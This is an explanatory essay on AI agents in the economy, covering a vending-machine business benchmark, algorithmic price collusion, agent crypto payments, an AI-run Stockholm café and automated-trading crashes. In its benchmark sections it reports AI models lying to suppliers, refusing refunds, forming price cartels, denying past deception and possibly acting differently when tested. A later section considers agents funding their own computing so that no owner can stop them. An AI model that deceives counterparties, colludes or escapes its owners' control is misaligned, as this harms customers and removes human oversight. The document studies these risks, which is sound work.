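The experiment in which agents most clearly get richer is *Vending-Bench 2*, by Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI models run businesses. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It finds wholesalers online, bargains by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the location. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and some customers demand refunds. Andon Labs tells the agent in the prompt that it will be judged "solely"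 on its final bank balance.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports the latest results, from late September. Each of the three new models ran the machine alone six times. They then competed in an "arena", where several agents have machines at the same spot and may trade or make agreements, but each is scored on its own balance.

| Model | Average balance after a year alone | Conduct |
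|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |

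The best model multiplied its money by 31. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000. The best score has been rising by $822 a month, and at that rate it would reach the human level in a little under five years.

These agents could easily have paid their own computing fees, which come to $104 a year for GPT-6 Sol and $810 for Astra. The profit came from having a vending machine in a good location as well as from the agent's skill, so this doesn't necessarily contradict Korinek's picture of machines that are "emancipated but broke". If anybody can hire Sol for $104 a year, the owner of the vending machine has no reason to let Sol keep the other $14,000.

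The agents' methods are more worrying than the amount they made. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged these lower prices "for months". It had dealt with that distributor for about three weeks. In another run, its supplier refused its request for a discount. It then told a competing supplier that it was paying the discounted prices, and the competitor matched them. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false figure as a lie only if the true one was visible to the model at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up.

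Agents in the arena also traded with one another without being asked to. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals who had run short. It also steered rivals towards expensive suppliers, denied this months later, and organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how another Claude model planned to make a competitor its wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". The same model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

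The agents followed their instructions literally and ignored the limits a sensible employee would have assumed. The imaginary company in the prompt asked for the highest possible bank balance and said that nothing else counted. A cartel serves that request, although the customers paying $3 for water had no say in it. But price-fixing is illegal in most countries, and few real owners would want a written record of it.

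Critch's argument about competition suggests that the least scrupulous agents should win, and a few of these results fit. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the model formed fewer cartels and made less money than its predecessors, and found no examples of their other deceptions. Opus 5.5, which considered collusion about thirty times and always declined, also made less than Opus 5. But Astra earned more than any of them without lying. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much money honesty costs, only that an honest model can earn the most.

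Conduct also changed a lot between releases, even though the market stayed the same. Cartels became rarer with Opus 4.8, appeared again in every game with Opus 5, and disappeared with Opus 5.5. Developers can evidently influence this behaviour, though perhaps not reliably. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, so an owner who trusted earlier GPT models would not have expected it.

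TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) warns that a simulation doesn't prove a model would behave the same way in a live business. A model might treat the simulation as a game in which bluffing is allowed. Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at Cambridge whom Futurism quotes, thinks models now have "a pretty good grasp on their situation". A model that suspects it is being tested could behave worse than usual because no one will be hurt, or better because it is being watched.

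### Collusion without a conversation

The vending-machine agents formed cartels in the traditional way, by writing to each other and agreeing on a price. Simpler programs had already learned to keep prices high without communicating. The standard demonstration is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, in which Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let pricing algorithms compete in a simulated market.

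The algorithms used Q-learning, a form of trial and error. Each kept a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each price it could charge next, given each combination of recent prices. Usually the algorithm chose the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes it tried another at random and adjusted the table according to what it earned. The programmers gave it no information about rivals or cartels.

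To measure the result, they compared profits with two benchmarks:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The score measures where the algorithms' profits fall between those of full competition, which scores 0, and those of a perfect cartel, which scores 1. If competitive sellers would earn 100 and a perfect cartel 150, algorithms that earn 140 score 0.8. In most of the simulations, the algorithms scored between 0.7 and 0.9.

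The algorithms kept prices high by learning to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually raised their prices again. Suppose each seller earns 14 a round at the high price and 10 in a price war, and a seller that undercuts its rival earns 18 for one round. Undercutting gains the seller 4 once, but if a five-round price war follows, it loses 4 a round, or 20 in all, so a seller that gives enough weight to future profits keeps its price high.

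The weakness of the result was that the algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. A shop that changes its prices once a day would take almost 1,400 years to get through 500,000 rounds. A company could train its algorithm in a simulation first, but the simulation would have to resemble the real market and the real rival.

Language models don't have this problem, because they have already learned a good deal about pricing in training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 set prices in a similar market. The agents saw recent prices and profits, wrote notes to themselves and reached prices well above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, although no prompt mentioned collusion. Small changes in the prompt's wording affected prices. Agents reminded that a lower price usually sells more units charged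 less than the others, but still more than the competitive level.

Collusion of this sort transfers money from customers to the sellers' owners. For now those owners are people, so it makes some people richer at others' expense without reducing the human share. The more immediate effect is on decisions, because owners who tell their agents to maximise long-run profit, without ever thinking about rivals, may end up in a cartel that none of them chose or has any evidence of.

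### Why a sandbox can't show growth

These experiments don't show whether an economy of agents would grow. Suppose sixteen agents in a closed world start with 1,000 coins each and trade for a hundred rounds. If four of them double their money, there are still only 16,000 coins, so the other twelve now have 667 each on average. Trade can't create coins, but it can still make everybody better off by moving things to whoever values them more, as happened with the bicycle and the ping-pong balls.

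Zhang and Shang's worlds are less closed, since solving puzzles adds energy:

total energy tomorrow = total energy today + rewards for puzzles − charges

Transfers don't appear in this equation because whatever one agent gives, another receives. Three puzzles a day can yield at most 14 + 22 + 34 = 70 units, however clever the agents are. At the rate they actually spent, that would support at most 14 agents. An agent with 1,000 units also earns no faster than one with 10, because it can't buy anything that would produce more energy; the puzzle world has no equivalent of the steel loop's robots.

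The vending machine has the same limit in a less obvious form. Astra has only one machine, which can sell only so many cans of soda, so a second year would presumably add another $15,000 or so while the first year's profit sat in the bank. If Astra could instead repeat its 31-fold gain every year, it would have nearly $15 million after three years. The customers are also part of the software. They buy more or less depending on the weather, the season and the price, but they never lose their jobs to AI agents, so the simulation can't produce the fall in spending that CitriniResearch described.

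A better test would let agents spend what they earn on more capacity, such as by renting computers to run extra copies of themselves. Even then, an agent that doubled its earnings every month by selling translations might only be taking work from human translators and other agents. To show that the economy had grown, researchers would have to find that the agents had added more output than everyone else had stopped producing.

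The experiments also don't show whether agents would choose to save, and much of the ownership argument depends on that. The vending prompt makes the bank balance the only goal. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) puts agents running on fourteen language models into laboratory asset markets and tells each one to maximise its own earnings. An agent that hoards money under such instructions is following them, so its behaviour doesn't show what it would do with money of its own. Zhang and Shang came closest to leaving the choice open, but their agents had no surplus to save.

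The people in these trials also didn't try to take back control. The vending agent is told in its prompt that its company will offer no further help, and Anthropic's staff couldn't step in once the bargaining had started, which Anthropic says it doesn't recommend for real use. Researchers could easily change this. Halfway through the simulated year, the owner could tell the agent that the cartel must end, the overcharged customers must get refunds and the machine will close on Friday. The researchers could then measure how much of the money was returned.

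## Agents in use: who already holds and spends money?

Some software already buys things without anyone approving each purchase, paying from either its user's account or a cryptocurrency wallet. The difference matters for control because users can cancel a card on their account, while anyone with the key to a wallet can spend what is in it.

### How an agent pays

An agent that uses somebody's card has to prove that the cardholder agreed. Google's AP2 standard does this with "mandates", which CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* describes as signed instructions about what an agent may do, under what conditions and within what limits. Suppose a mother signs a mandate for one pair of football boots, for at most $60, by Friday. Her agent compares shops and picks a pair, and the shop checks her signature and the limits. The charge goes to her card,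 so the agent never holds any money.

Cards are too expensive for very small purchases. Payment processors charge about $0.30 plus a percentage per payment, according to *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026). An agent that paid separately for a thousand database lookups at $0.001 each would spend $1 on the lookups and at least $300 on fees. Asking a person to approve each payment would also cost too much. CryptoSlate estimates that one confirmation costs 3 to 10 cents if the person's time is worth $25 an hour.

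The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase built a payment protocol called x402 for purchases like these. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains how it works, and a typical purchase goes like this:

1. The agent asks a server for something, such as a weather forecast.
2. The server replies with the web's standard code 402, "Payment Required", and a price, say $0.001.
3. The agent signs an authorisation to pay that amount from its wallet and repeats the request with the signature attached.
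4. A third party called a facilitator checks the signature, records the transfer on a blockchain (a public record of payments) and pays the network's fee, known as gas.
5. The server sends the forecast.

The money is nearly always USDC, a digital coin that its issuer, the company Circle, keeps at a value of one dollar.

A wallet's key is a secret number that produces signatures other people can check. The agent's software uses the key, but others may be able to use it too. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that look after the wallets of many customers' agents and top them up from a single pool of money. Xu writes that everything today's agents do ultimately depends on a human who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the keys.

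That could change, because a program can generate a key without anyone's permission. Somebody would still have to put money in the wallet, and whoever runs the computer could normally read the key. Xu points to processors with a sealed area that can show outsiders that the program hasn't been altered and its keys haven't leaked. An agent running on one could, in practice, control money that no person could access.

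### Who is paying whom?

Since mid-July 2026, a wallet on Base, a blockchain built by Coinbase, has sent about 0.7 cents to the same address roughly three times a second. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counted 13.2 million of these payments in 52 days, while the receiving address made only six payments. On another blockchain, Polygon, a few hundred wallets sent a few dozen others 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent. These two sets of repeated payments made up 83% of the payments that Bitquery attributed to agents, leaving about 2.2 million a month.

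It is hard to say how many of those payments involved AI. A blockchain shows that a key signed a payment, but not who or what used the key. Hodge (2026) notes in *Who's Actually Paying?* that scheduled scripts and load tests leave the same record as an agent. Any total therefore depends on which payments the analyst excludes. That includes the total in *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, published by a16z crypto, which invests in the industry.

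| Count | Coverage | Value before screening | Value after screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | $44.1 million | $0.19–20.3 million |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, since May 2025 | $52.7 million | $0.15–1.9 million |
| a16z crypto | 30 days | $3 million | $1.6 million |
| Bitquery | Five blockchains, August 2026 | $2.59 billion | $317 million |

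Bitquery's figures are so much larger because it counted every USDC payment that uses the same kind of signature. It excluded only one contract, which people use to move coins between blockchains. The remaining $317 million includes a trading venue's transactions and large transfers between people, so it isn't an estimate of what agents spend.

Ling and colleagues went furthest in working out who was paying whom, by tracing where each wallet's starting money came from and where the sellers' takings went. Of the 137 million payments on Base, 21% were fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or money circulated in a closed group of wallets. Another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets, most of which had the same source of funds, and only 15% went to anyone outside.

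In one such group, one funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single hub, which sent 98% of the money back to the funder. This cost the funder $6,917, or about a dollar for every 4,600 payments. Ling and colleagues don't claim to know the reason. The group might be inflating its numbers, or it might be a company keeping its internal accounts on a blockchain. Three other wallets are harder to explain innocently, because they paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025 and then stopped within two seconds of one another.

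Operators have a motive to do this, because public lists rank services by number of payments and the facilitators cover the gas fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that gas for all 137 million payments would cost about $356,000. When the largest facilitator began charging a fee on 1 January 2026, the number of payments began its largest sustained fall, though some groups of wallets shut down at about the same time.

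Genuine trade on Base is therefore between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The lower figure counts only payments that demonstrably went from outside payers to a service listed in x402's main public catalogue. The upper figure is the most that could remain after excluding provably fictitious payments. Sellers outside the catalogue may be private businesses or ordinary wallets, and it's impossible to tell which from the blockchain.

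Hodge, who works at the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, used different filters. He excluded wallets that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which removed about half the money. He then used two tests to identify which of the remaining payers behaved like agents. The looser test required small payments of varying amounts, and payers who met it accounted for 7.5% of the money. The stricter test also required the pattern to last for months and the payer either to use several sellers or to appear in a public register of agents. Payers who met it accounted for only 0.6% of the money. Both tests may miss some agents, such as one that buys the same forecast every morning, because its payments don't vary.

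Some of the rest was speculation. Hodge found that much of the activity in late 2025 was consistent with people creating joke cryptocurrencies, and Ling and colleagues link the October surge to a new coin that people got by making x402 payments. Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon real or gamed* reports that a filter from the data company Artemis marked 64% of payments that winter as manipulated, and 90% on the worst day. Artemis keeps its method secret so that operators can't adapt to it, but this also prevents outsiders from checking it. The $1.6 million figure from a16z crypto also comes from an Artemis filter. The total reported for those 30 days was $24 million, but only $3 million appeared on the blockchain.

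x402 isn't the only way for agents to pay, but the alternatives are either new or hard to see. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* reports that a rival protocol handled about $25,000 in its first few weeks, in spring 2026. When an agent uses a person's card, the purchase doesn't appear on a blockchain at all. Agents acting for shoppers may therefore spend far more than these counts suggest, but that money belongs to the shoppers.

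### Do the sellers buy anything?

In a machine economy, AI systems would have to be both the buyers and the sellers, as in Alexander's steel and robot loop, where each seller is also a buyer. But payments on Base mostly flow in one direction. Ling and colleagues found that they form separate stars, in which many wallets pay a hub that sends hardly anything back or on to other sellers. A fifth of payments went to recipients that never paid anyone. Where money on Base does circulate, it mostly stays within a single group of linked wallets.

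This doesn't prove that the sellers buy nothing. An ordinary company that bills its customers for data would also look like a star, even if it paid for its own computers by bank transfer.

The timing of the payments suggests that people are still behind much of the genuine demand. Ling and colleagues measured how strongly each payer's activity varies over the day, where 0 means it is the same at every hour. Wallets in the fictitious group had a median of 0.08. Wallets that paid catalogued services and belonged to no known operator had a median of 0.79, as one would expect if their activity followed people's waking hours.

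Ordinary business spending follows a similar pattern. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports an analysis by economists at Ramp, which issues corporate cards. They reasoned that if agents worked by themselves around the clock, businesses' use of AI would be spread more evenly across the week than their other spending. A perfectly even spread would give Sunday a seventh of the total, or 14.3%. Sunday's share fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as for card payments. The economists concluded that employees still start and supervise most AI use.

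That conclusion is slightly stronger than the data support. An agent that answers customers' questions is busiest when customers are awake, even if no employee supervises it. But its work still comes from people, so the weekly pattern is evidence that agents don't mainly serve one another.

The same article reports that Anthropic took in $13.1 billion in the first half of 2026 from customers who pay by usage. That is about 650 times the most that Ling and colleagues could attribute to genuine x402 trade on Base over nine months. Nearly all the money spent on AI work goes through ordinary bills that companies pay.

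The totals are tiny compared with the whole economy. The United States produces more than $30 trillion of goods and services a year, or about $57 million a minute. The $52.7 million that Hodge has counted since May 2025, including payments that wallets made to themselves, is less than one minute's output. He estimates that agents move $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which the American economy produces in about a hundredth of a second. Even this comparison overstates the agents' share, because data bought for a program would often be an input, which GDP doesn't count separately.

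The number of payments is a poor guide to whether agents' spending is growing quickly. On the blockchains that Bitquery could follow all year, the number of payments more than tripled between January and August 2026, while their value barely changed. CryptoSlate reports that the adjusted value of x402 payments had fallen 77% from its November 2025 peak of $5.15 million.

### A café with an AI manager

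Andon Labs, the company behind the vending-machine simulation, also lets agents run real businesses. This work expanded from a machine in Anthropic's office to shops and cafés within a year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Andon Labs, not the AI, employs the people who work in the shops.

A café opened in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 with human baristas and an agent called Mona as the manager. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Andon Labs sent Mona the lease, and the agent listed tasks that included registering a food business and paying a $13,000 deposit on time. Mona then advertised for staff, held interviews and hired two baristas. The café took in over $4,000 in its first two weeks. Mona also charged a customer $952 for 300 free-coffee vouchers to give away, and charged a startup $317 to name a pastry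 after it for three months.

The early sales didn't cover the costs. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reported that a screen on the café's wall in June showed 18,486 kronor left from a starting stake of 300,000, so 94% of the money had gone in less than three months. Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026) had reported in May that much of the spending was on one-time set-up costs, so the low balance makes the business look worse than it was.

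Set-up costs can't explain the November figures. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running Mona's language model cost at least as much as the café took in, leaving nothing for beans, wages or rent. If the café had eight purchases of $6 each in a day, a computing bill equal to its takings would be $48, or about $17,500 a year at that rate. Running GPT-6 Astra in the vending-machine simulation cost $810 for the whole year. An agent managing a real café presumably has to handle far more messages than one in a simulation, including questions from baristas and delivery drivers.

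Mona made some of its mistakes because it knew little about the physical place. It booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff, and arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver couldn't get in. The staff have more success with practical objections. When one barista, Kajetan Grzelczak, pointed out that sandwiches made in advance went bad before anyone bought them, Mona agreed to stop.

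Andon Labs owns Mona and lets it make the daily decisions, but can still correct them. The company switched Mona from a Google model to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, apparently to see how differently it would run the café. Grzelczak found the new manager more controlling. It checked the stock down to the box and asked why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns. The baristas had no say in the switch, which the company could make without closing the café.

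A visitor asked in June whether the café should make a lot of money, and Mona replied, "We have to make money because otherwise we cannot survive". The café was still unprofitable in November, long after most of its original money had gone, but it has survived so far, presumably on Andon Labs' money.

Truth Terminal, a chatbot, became linked to a cryptocurrency fortune in 2024. A chatbot has no legal title to coins, and it has practical control of them only if no person can use the wallet's key. Such a fortune is also weak evidence that a chatbot can earn a living, because a coin's price can soar when people expect others to pay more for it, even if the chatbot has never sold anything.

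### Could an agent pay its own way?

To support itself, an agent would have to earn enough from customers to cover its computing and other costs, month after month, without gifts from an owner. Mona is far from doing this. Selling data or software online should be easier, because the seller doesn't have to pay baristas or rent.

Most sellers earn almost nothing. Bitquery found that the median seller on Base took in $2.50 in August. Ling and colleagues found 25,163 offers on Base in the x402 catalogue but only 811 different recipients, of whom 249 had ever earned at least $10.

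The busiest sellers do better, and their revenue might cover the costs of an agent that needs little computing. GPT-6 Sol used $104 worth of computing to run the simulated vending machine for a year, or $8.67 a month. The median payment on Base is about $0.006, so a seller would need about 1,450 sales a month to cover that cost. In July, 95 sellers on Base received at least 1,000 payments. Nearly all of them were still trading in August, compared with less than 5% of the 79,000 sellers that received fewer than ten payments.

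None of this shows that any of the 95 is an AI agent paying for its own computing. They could equally be companies' ordinary data services, and some of their customers may be their own wallets. Neither the café's accounts nor the payment counts show an agent that has supported itself for months without help, though they couldn't rule one out, since its wallet would look like any other on a blockchain.

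Xu proposes a way to make such agents common. Owners of computer chips would list their prices on a blockchain, agents would bid for time on the chips and pay from their own wallets, and a program would release the payments automatically. An agent could then earn money, spend it on computing and keep running without a bank account or a human sponsor. Xu sees this as the foundation of an economy in which agents are the equals of people. But machines, as Xu notes, have no drive of their own to survive or prosper, so somebody would have to give the agent the goal of staying in business.

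In June 2026, researchers at the Initiative for Cryptocurrencies and Contracts, an academic group, warned about agents that use their own money to keep running. In the café's case, Andon Labs could stop Mona by no longer paying the computing bill. But an agent that paid its own bill would keep running even if its creator lost interest or died.

Finding the person responsible could also be difficult. Hodge points out that x402 wasn't designed to identify who is behind a payment, and that most participants don't use the public registers where people can declare which agents are theirs. Banks often look for unusually large transfers, but agents make a great many tiny payments, which checks designed for people's spending can miss.

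For now, though, an agent with its own money would still depend on companies that a government can reach. Somebody owns the computer it runs on. On Base, a single facilitator handles nearly two thirds of x402 payments, according to Ling and colleagues. Hodge found that 99.6% of the money is in USDC, which Circle can freeze in any wallet. An agent could switch to a currency that no company can freeze, such as bitcoin, but it would struggle to spend that currency because nearly every seller in the x402 catalogue asks for USDC.

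## Financial markets: what decades of automated trading show

AI agents spend tiny sums online, but simpler programs have been trading enormous sums with one another in financial markets for decades. These markets are the closest today's economy comes to machines dealing with machines.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, are usually estimated to account for about half of the trading in American shares. That estimate is rough and some years old, and estimates that count every order a program sends are higher. Both measure trading volume, which is a poor guide to who makes the investment decisions. Suppose the managers of a pension fund decide to sell a million shares, and a program splits the sale into 5,000 small orders. All 5,000 count as algorithmic, although people decided what to sell. If a high-frequency firm buys those shares and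 sells them to an insurer a second later, the trading volume is twice that of a direct sale, but the insurer ends up with the same shares.

### Half an hour in May 2010

The best-documented failure of automated trading is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated it together, and the CFTC's *STAFF REPORT ON MAY 6, 2010 MARKET EVENTS* (2010) collects their findings. Markets were already nervous before the crash. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) blames bad economic news from Europe and says that by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers.

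At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company wanted to protect shares it already owned against a fall. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains the rule that the program followed, regardless of price or time:

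contracts sold this minute = 0.09 × contracts everybody traded last minute

If 8,000 contracts change hands each minute, a program following this rule sells 720 a minute and takes an hour and three quarters to sell all 75,000. If panic raises trading to 40,000 a minute, it sells 3,600 a minute and finishes in 21 minutes. The real program took about 20 minutes. When the same company had earlier sold as many contracts, partly by hand and with attention to price, the sale took more than five hours.

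High-frequency firms bought many of the first contracts. But they avoid holding much for long, so a few minutes later they started selling too, often to one another. In 14 seconds, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of the total, but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock exchanges. The E-mini lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

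At 2:45:28, a safety program at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Buyers came back during the pause, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed, even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

A separate crisis hit individual shares. Many firms had programs set to stop trading when prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. When so many stopped at once, some shares had almost no real buyers left. A few sold for a cent, and others for $100,000. By 3 p.m. most prices were back to normal, and the exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 of the most absurd trades. The Dow Jones index, which had dropped by nearly 1,000 points, ended the day down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

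People lost control of moment-to-moment decisions that afternoon but could still correct the result. They had used part of that power long before, when the exchange wrote its rule for stopping trading, because nobody can decide anything useful in five seconds. They also didn't need to understand the crash to stop it. Regulators took nearly five months to explain half an hour of trading, and their explanation was incomplete. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel.

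American exchanges now pause trading in a single stock for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a band around its recent average. They stop the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, during a fall caused by the Covid-19 pandemic rather than by automated trading.

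### A book about flies

In *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander mentioned the $20 million fly book as an example of an "accidental stable loop". The biologist Michael Eisen, who noticed the book on Amazon in April 2011, worked out what had happened. Two sellers were each setting their price by a formula, about once a day:

first seller's price = 0.9983 × second seller's price

second seller's price = 1.2706 × first seller's price

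The first seller wanted to undercut the competition slightly. Eisen guessed that the second seller didn't own the book and planned to buy the first seller's copy if anybody ordered it. One round of both formulas multiplies the price by 0.9983 × 1.2706, or about 1.27. Starting at $40, the price would pass $23 million after 56 rounds, or about eight weeks. The actual price peaked at $23,698,655.93. Then the first seller cut its price to about $106, presumably because a person had noticed.

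Each formula was reasonable by itself, and nobody had chosen the result. The loop was unstable, and it wasn't an economy, since the sellers produced nothing and sold nothing at those prices. A price spiral like this one can run only until somebody has to pay, whereas the steel loop could grow for decades because each round made more robots.

### Many traders, few models

In *Financial Stability Challenges in the Age of AI*, Korinek (2025) told European regulators that the risk of the next crash comes from the agent economy, because agents are faster and more opaque than earlier programs. His first example of automated instability was "portfolio insurance", a strategy that sold futures whenever share prices fell. Many investors were using it in October 1987, when American shares lost more than a fifth of their value in one day. Share prices took almost two years to recover, whereas in the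 2010 crash they recovered the same afternoon.

The market was in danger in 1987 because so many investors followed the same rule. Suppose each of 1,000 traders has a 10% chance of selling on a piece of bad news. If they decide independently, the number of sellers will nearly always be between 70 and 130. If they all rely on the same model, there is a 90% chance that nobody sells and a 10% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is 100 in both cases, so studying one trader at a time would not reveal the difference.

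In November 2026, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned about this kind of herding. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports his concern that traders may rely on a few models trained on overlapping data. He also mentioned research in which self-learning programs colluded without being told to, as the pricing algorithms did in the laboratory. According to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*, 87% of the people the Fed surveyed for its latest stability report named AI as a risk. Their worries also included cyberattacks and a fall in share prices if AI companies earn less than investors hope, so the figure doesn't measure fear of trading agents specifically.

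In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the possibility that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and then act to make it more likely. A person who did that on purpose would be breaking the law, but intent is harder to prove when a model does it.

Most of this is still a warning about the future. In late 2024, the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority asked financial companies how they used AI, and found that only 2% of uses involved fully autonomous decisions. Agents have improved a lot since then, so the share may well be higher now. Regulators may be slow to notice a change. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, reported in October 2025 that most of them were at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance.

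### Could household agents empty the banks?

Banks pay very little interest on many accounts because customers rarely bother to move their money. In a September 2026 note, "Is an agentic bank run coming?", Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment company Apollo, asked whether AI agents would change that. BTC-ECHO's *Unterschätzte Gefahr durch KI-Agenten* summarises the note. American checking accounts pay 0.1% on average, while some online competitors pay 3–5%. On $10,000, that is $10 a year compared with $300–500. An agent such as Meta's Muse could move the money automatically and bring it back in time to pay the bills.

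American households held $5.4 trillion in checking accounts and cash in mid-2026, according to World Journal's *AI協助家庭理財追高利 經濟學家：恐引爆銀行擠兌潮*. If all of it earned 4% instead of 0.1%, households would gain about $210 billion a year, mostly at the banks' expense. Slok's warning depends on every household using agents to seek higher interest, which would threaten the cheap deposits that banks use to make loans. Apollo competes with banks as a lender, so it has some stake in this warning, though that doesn't make the warning wrong.

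The change Slok describes differs from an ordinary bank run, in which customers fear that their bank will fail. Most of the money that leaves a 0.1% account ends up in another bank, so the banking system keeps most of its deposits but pays more interest on them. A bank can also keep its customers by offering them higher rates. That lowers its profits and may make loans more expensive, but it doesn't necessarily put the bank in danger of collapse.

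Withdrawals are more dangerous to a bank when they happen quickly. Suppose all of a bank's customers would move their deposits for a better rate, but each compares rates only once every two years. The bank then loses about 0.14% of its deposits a day, and has time to raise its own rate or sell bonds. If the customers' AI agents compare rates every hour, the bank could lose all its deposits within an hour. Even though its loans are good, it can't collect the money in time, because the borrowers don't have to repay for years.

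Barr fears bank runs that unfold in minutes, faster than banks can raise cash or regulators can step in, according to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026). People with phones can already start a run quickly. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, in one day. A false rumour might now be enough to cause a run. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares this risk with a fraud in 1814, when a man in uniform arrived at an inn in Dover and falsely claimed that Napoleon was dead. The London market rallied before anyone exposed the hoax. A convincing fake video could set off a bank run before anyone could check it, and agents would leave less time to check.

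There are good reasons to doubt that AI agents will cause bank runs soon. *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) cites technical obstacles and customers' inertia. Plaid, which connects Muse to people's bank accounts, says that Muse can read balances and transactions. World Journal's *AI幫你自動搬錢賺高利息 新型「銀行擠兌」要來了* points out that Plaid's announcement doesn't mention moving money.

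The inertia is strong. Apollo's *Many fintech companies are offering higher yields on deposits* (2025), a chart published almost a year before Slok's warning, showed much the same gap. When American interest rates rose from April 2022, deposits fell by $860 billion in about a year, or less than 5%, according to research described in Patria.cz's *Víkendář*. But two thirds of the money had left before Silicon Valley Bank failed, so customers were mostly looking for better returns, which deposit insurance doesn't discourage. McKinsey's *The end of inertia* argues that banks earn their margins because most customers don't make the most of every dollar every day, and that even partial adoption of agents could shrink those margins noticeably.

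Bank of America's analysts expect banks to respond with AI tools of their own, according to Mediafax's *IA ar putea da peste cap sistemul bancar*. That could protect banks' profits without slowing bank runs. Central banks could lend more readily to troubled banks, but the IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) warns that this might cost central banks money and encourage banks to take more risk. The paper concludes that no combination of measures removes the danger completely.

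In all these cases the deposits still belong to people. But a run that bankrupts a sound bank can stop a builder from getting a loan, so automated decisions about savings could affect what gets built.

### Trading, investment and growth

When someone buys a share, the money usually goes to the previous owner, not the company. A company funds a new factory by issuing shares or bonds, borrowing from a bank or keeping its profits. Even then, the economy grows only if the factory produces something useful. In the worst twenty minutes of the flash crash, traders exchanged about $56 billion of shares, but little of that counted toward GDP beyond the brokers' fees.

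Trading still affects investment through prices, since a company with expensive shares can raise money cheaply. But a price has to stay wrong for some time before it changes anybody's plans, and the 2010 crash was over too soon to do that. Even after the 1987 crash, the American economy grew by about 4% the following year. Bad lending by people has so far harmed growth more than fast automated trading has. It led to the 2008 crisis, which did far more damage than either crash. NDTV Profit points out that people made the decisions behind that crisis, sometimes without understanding the securities they were selling.

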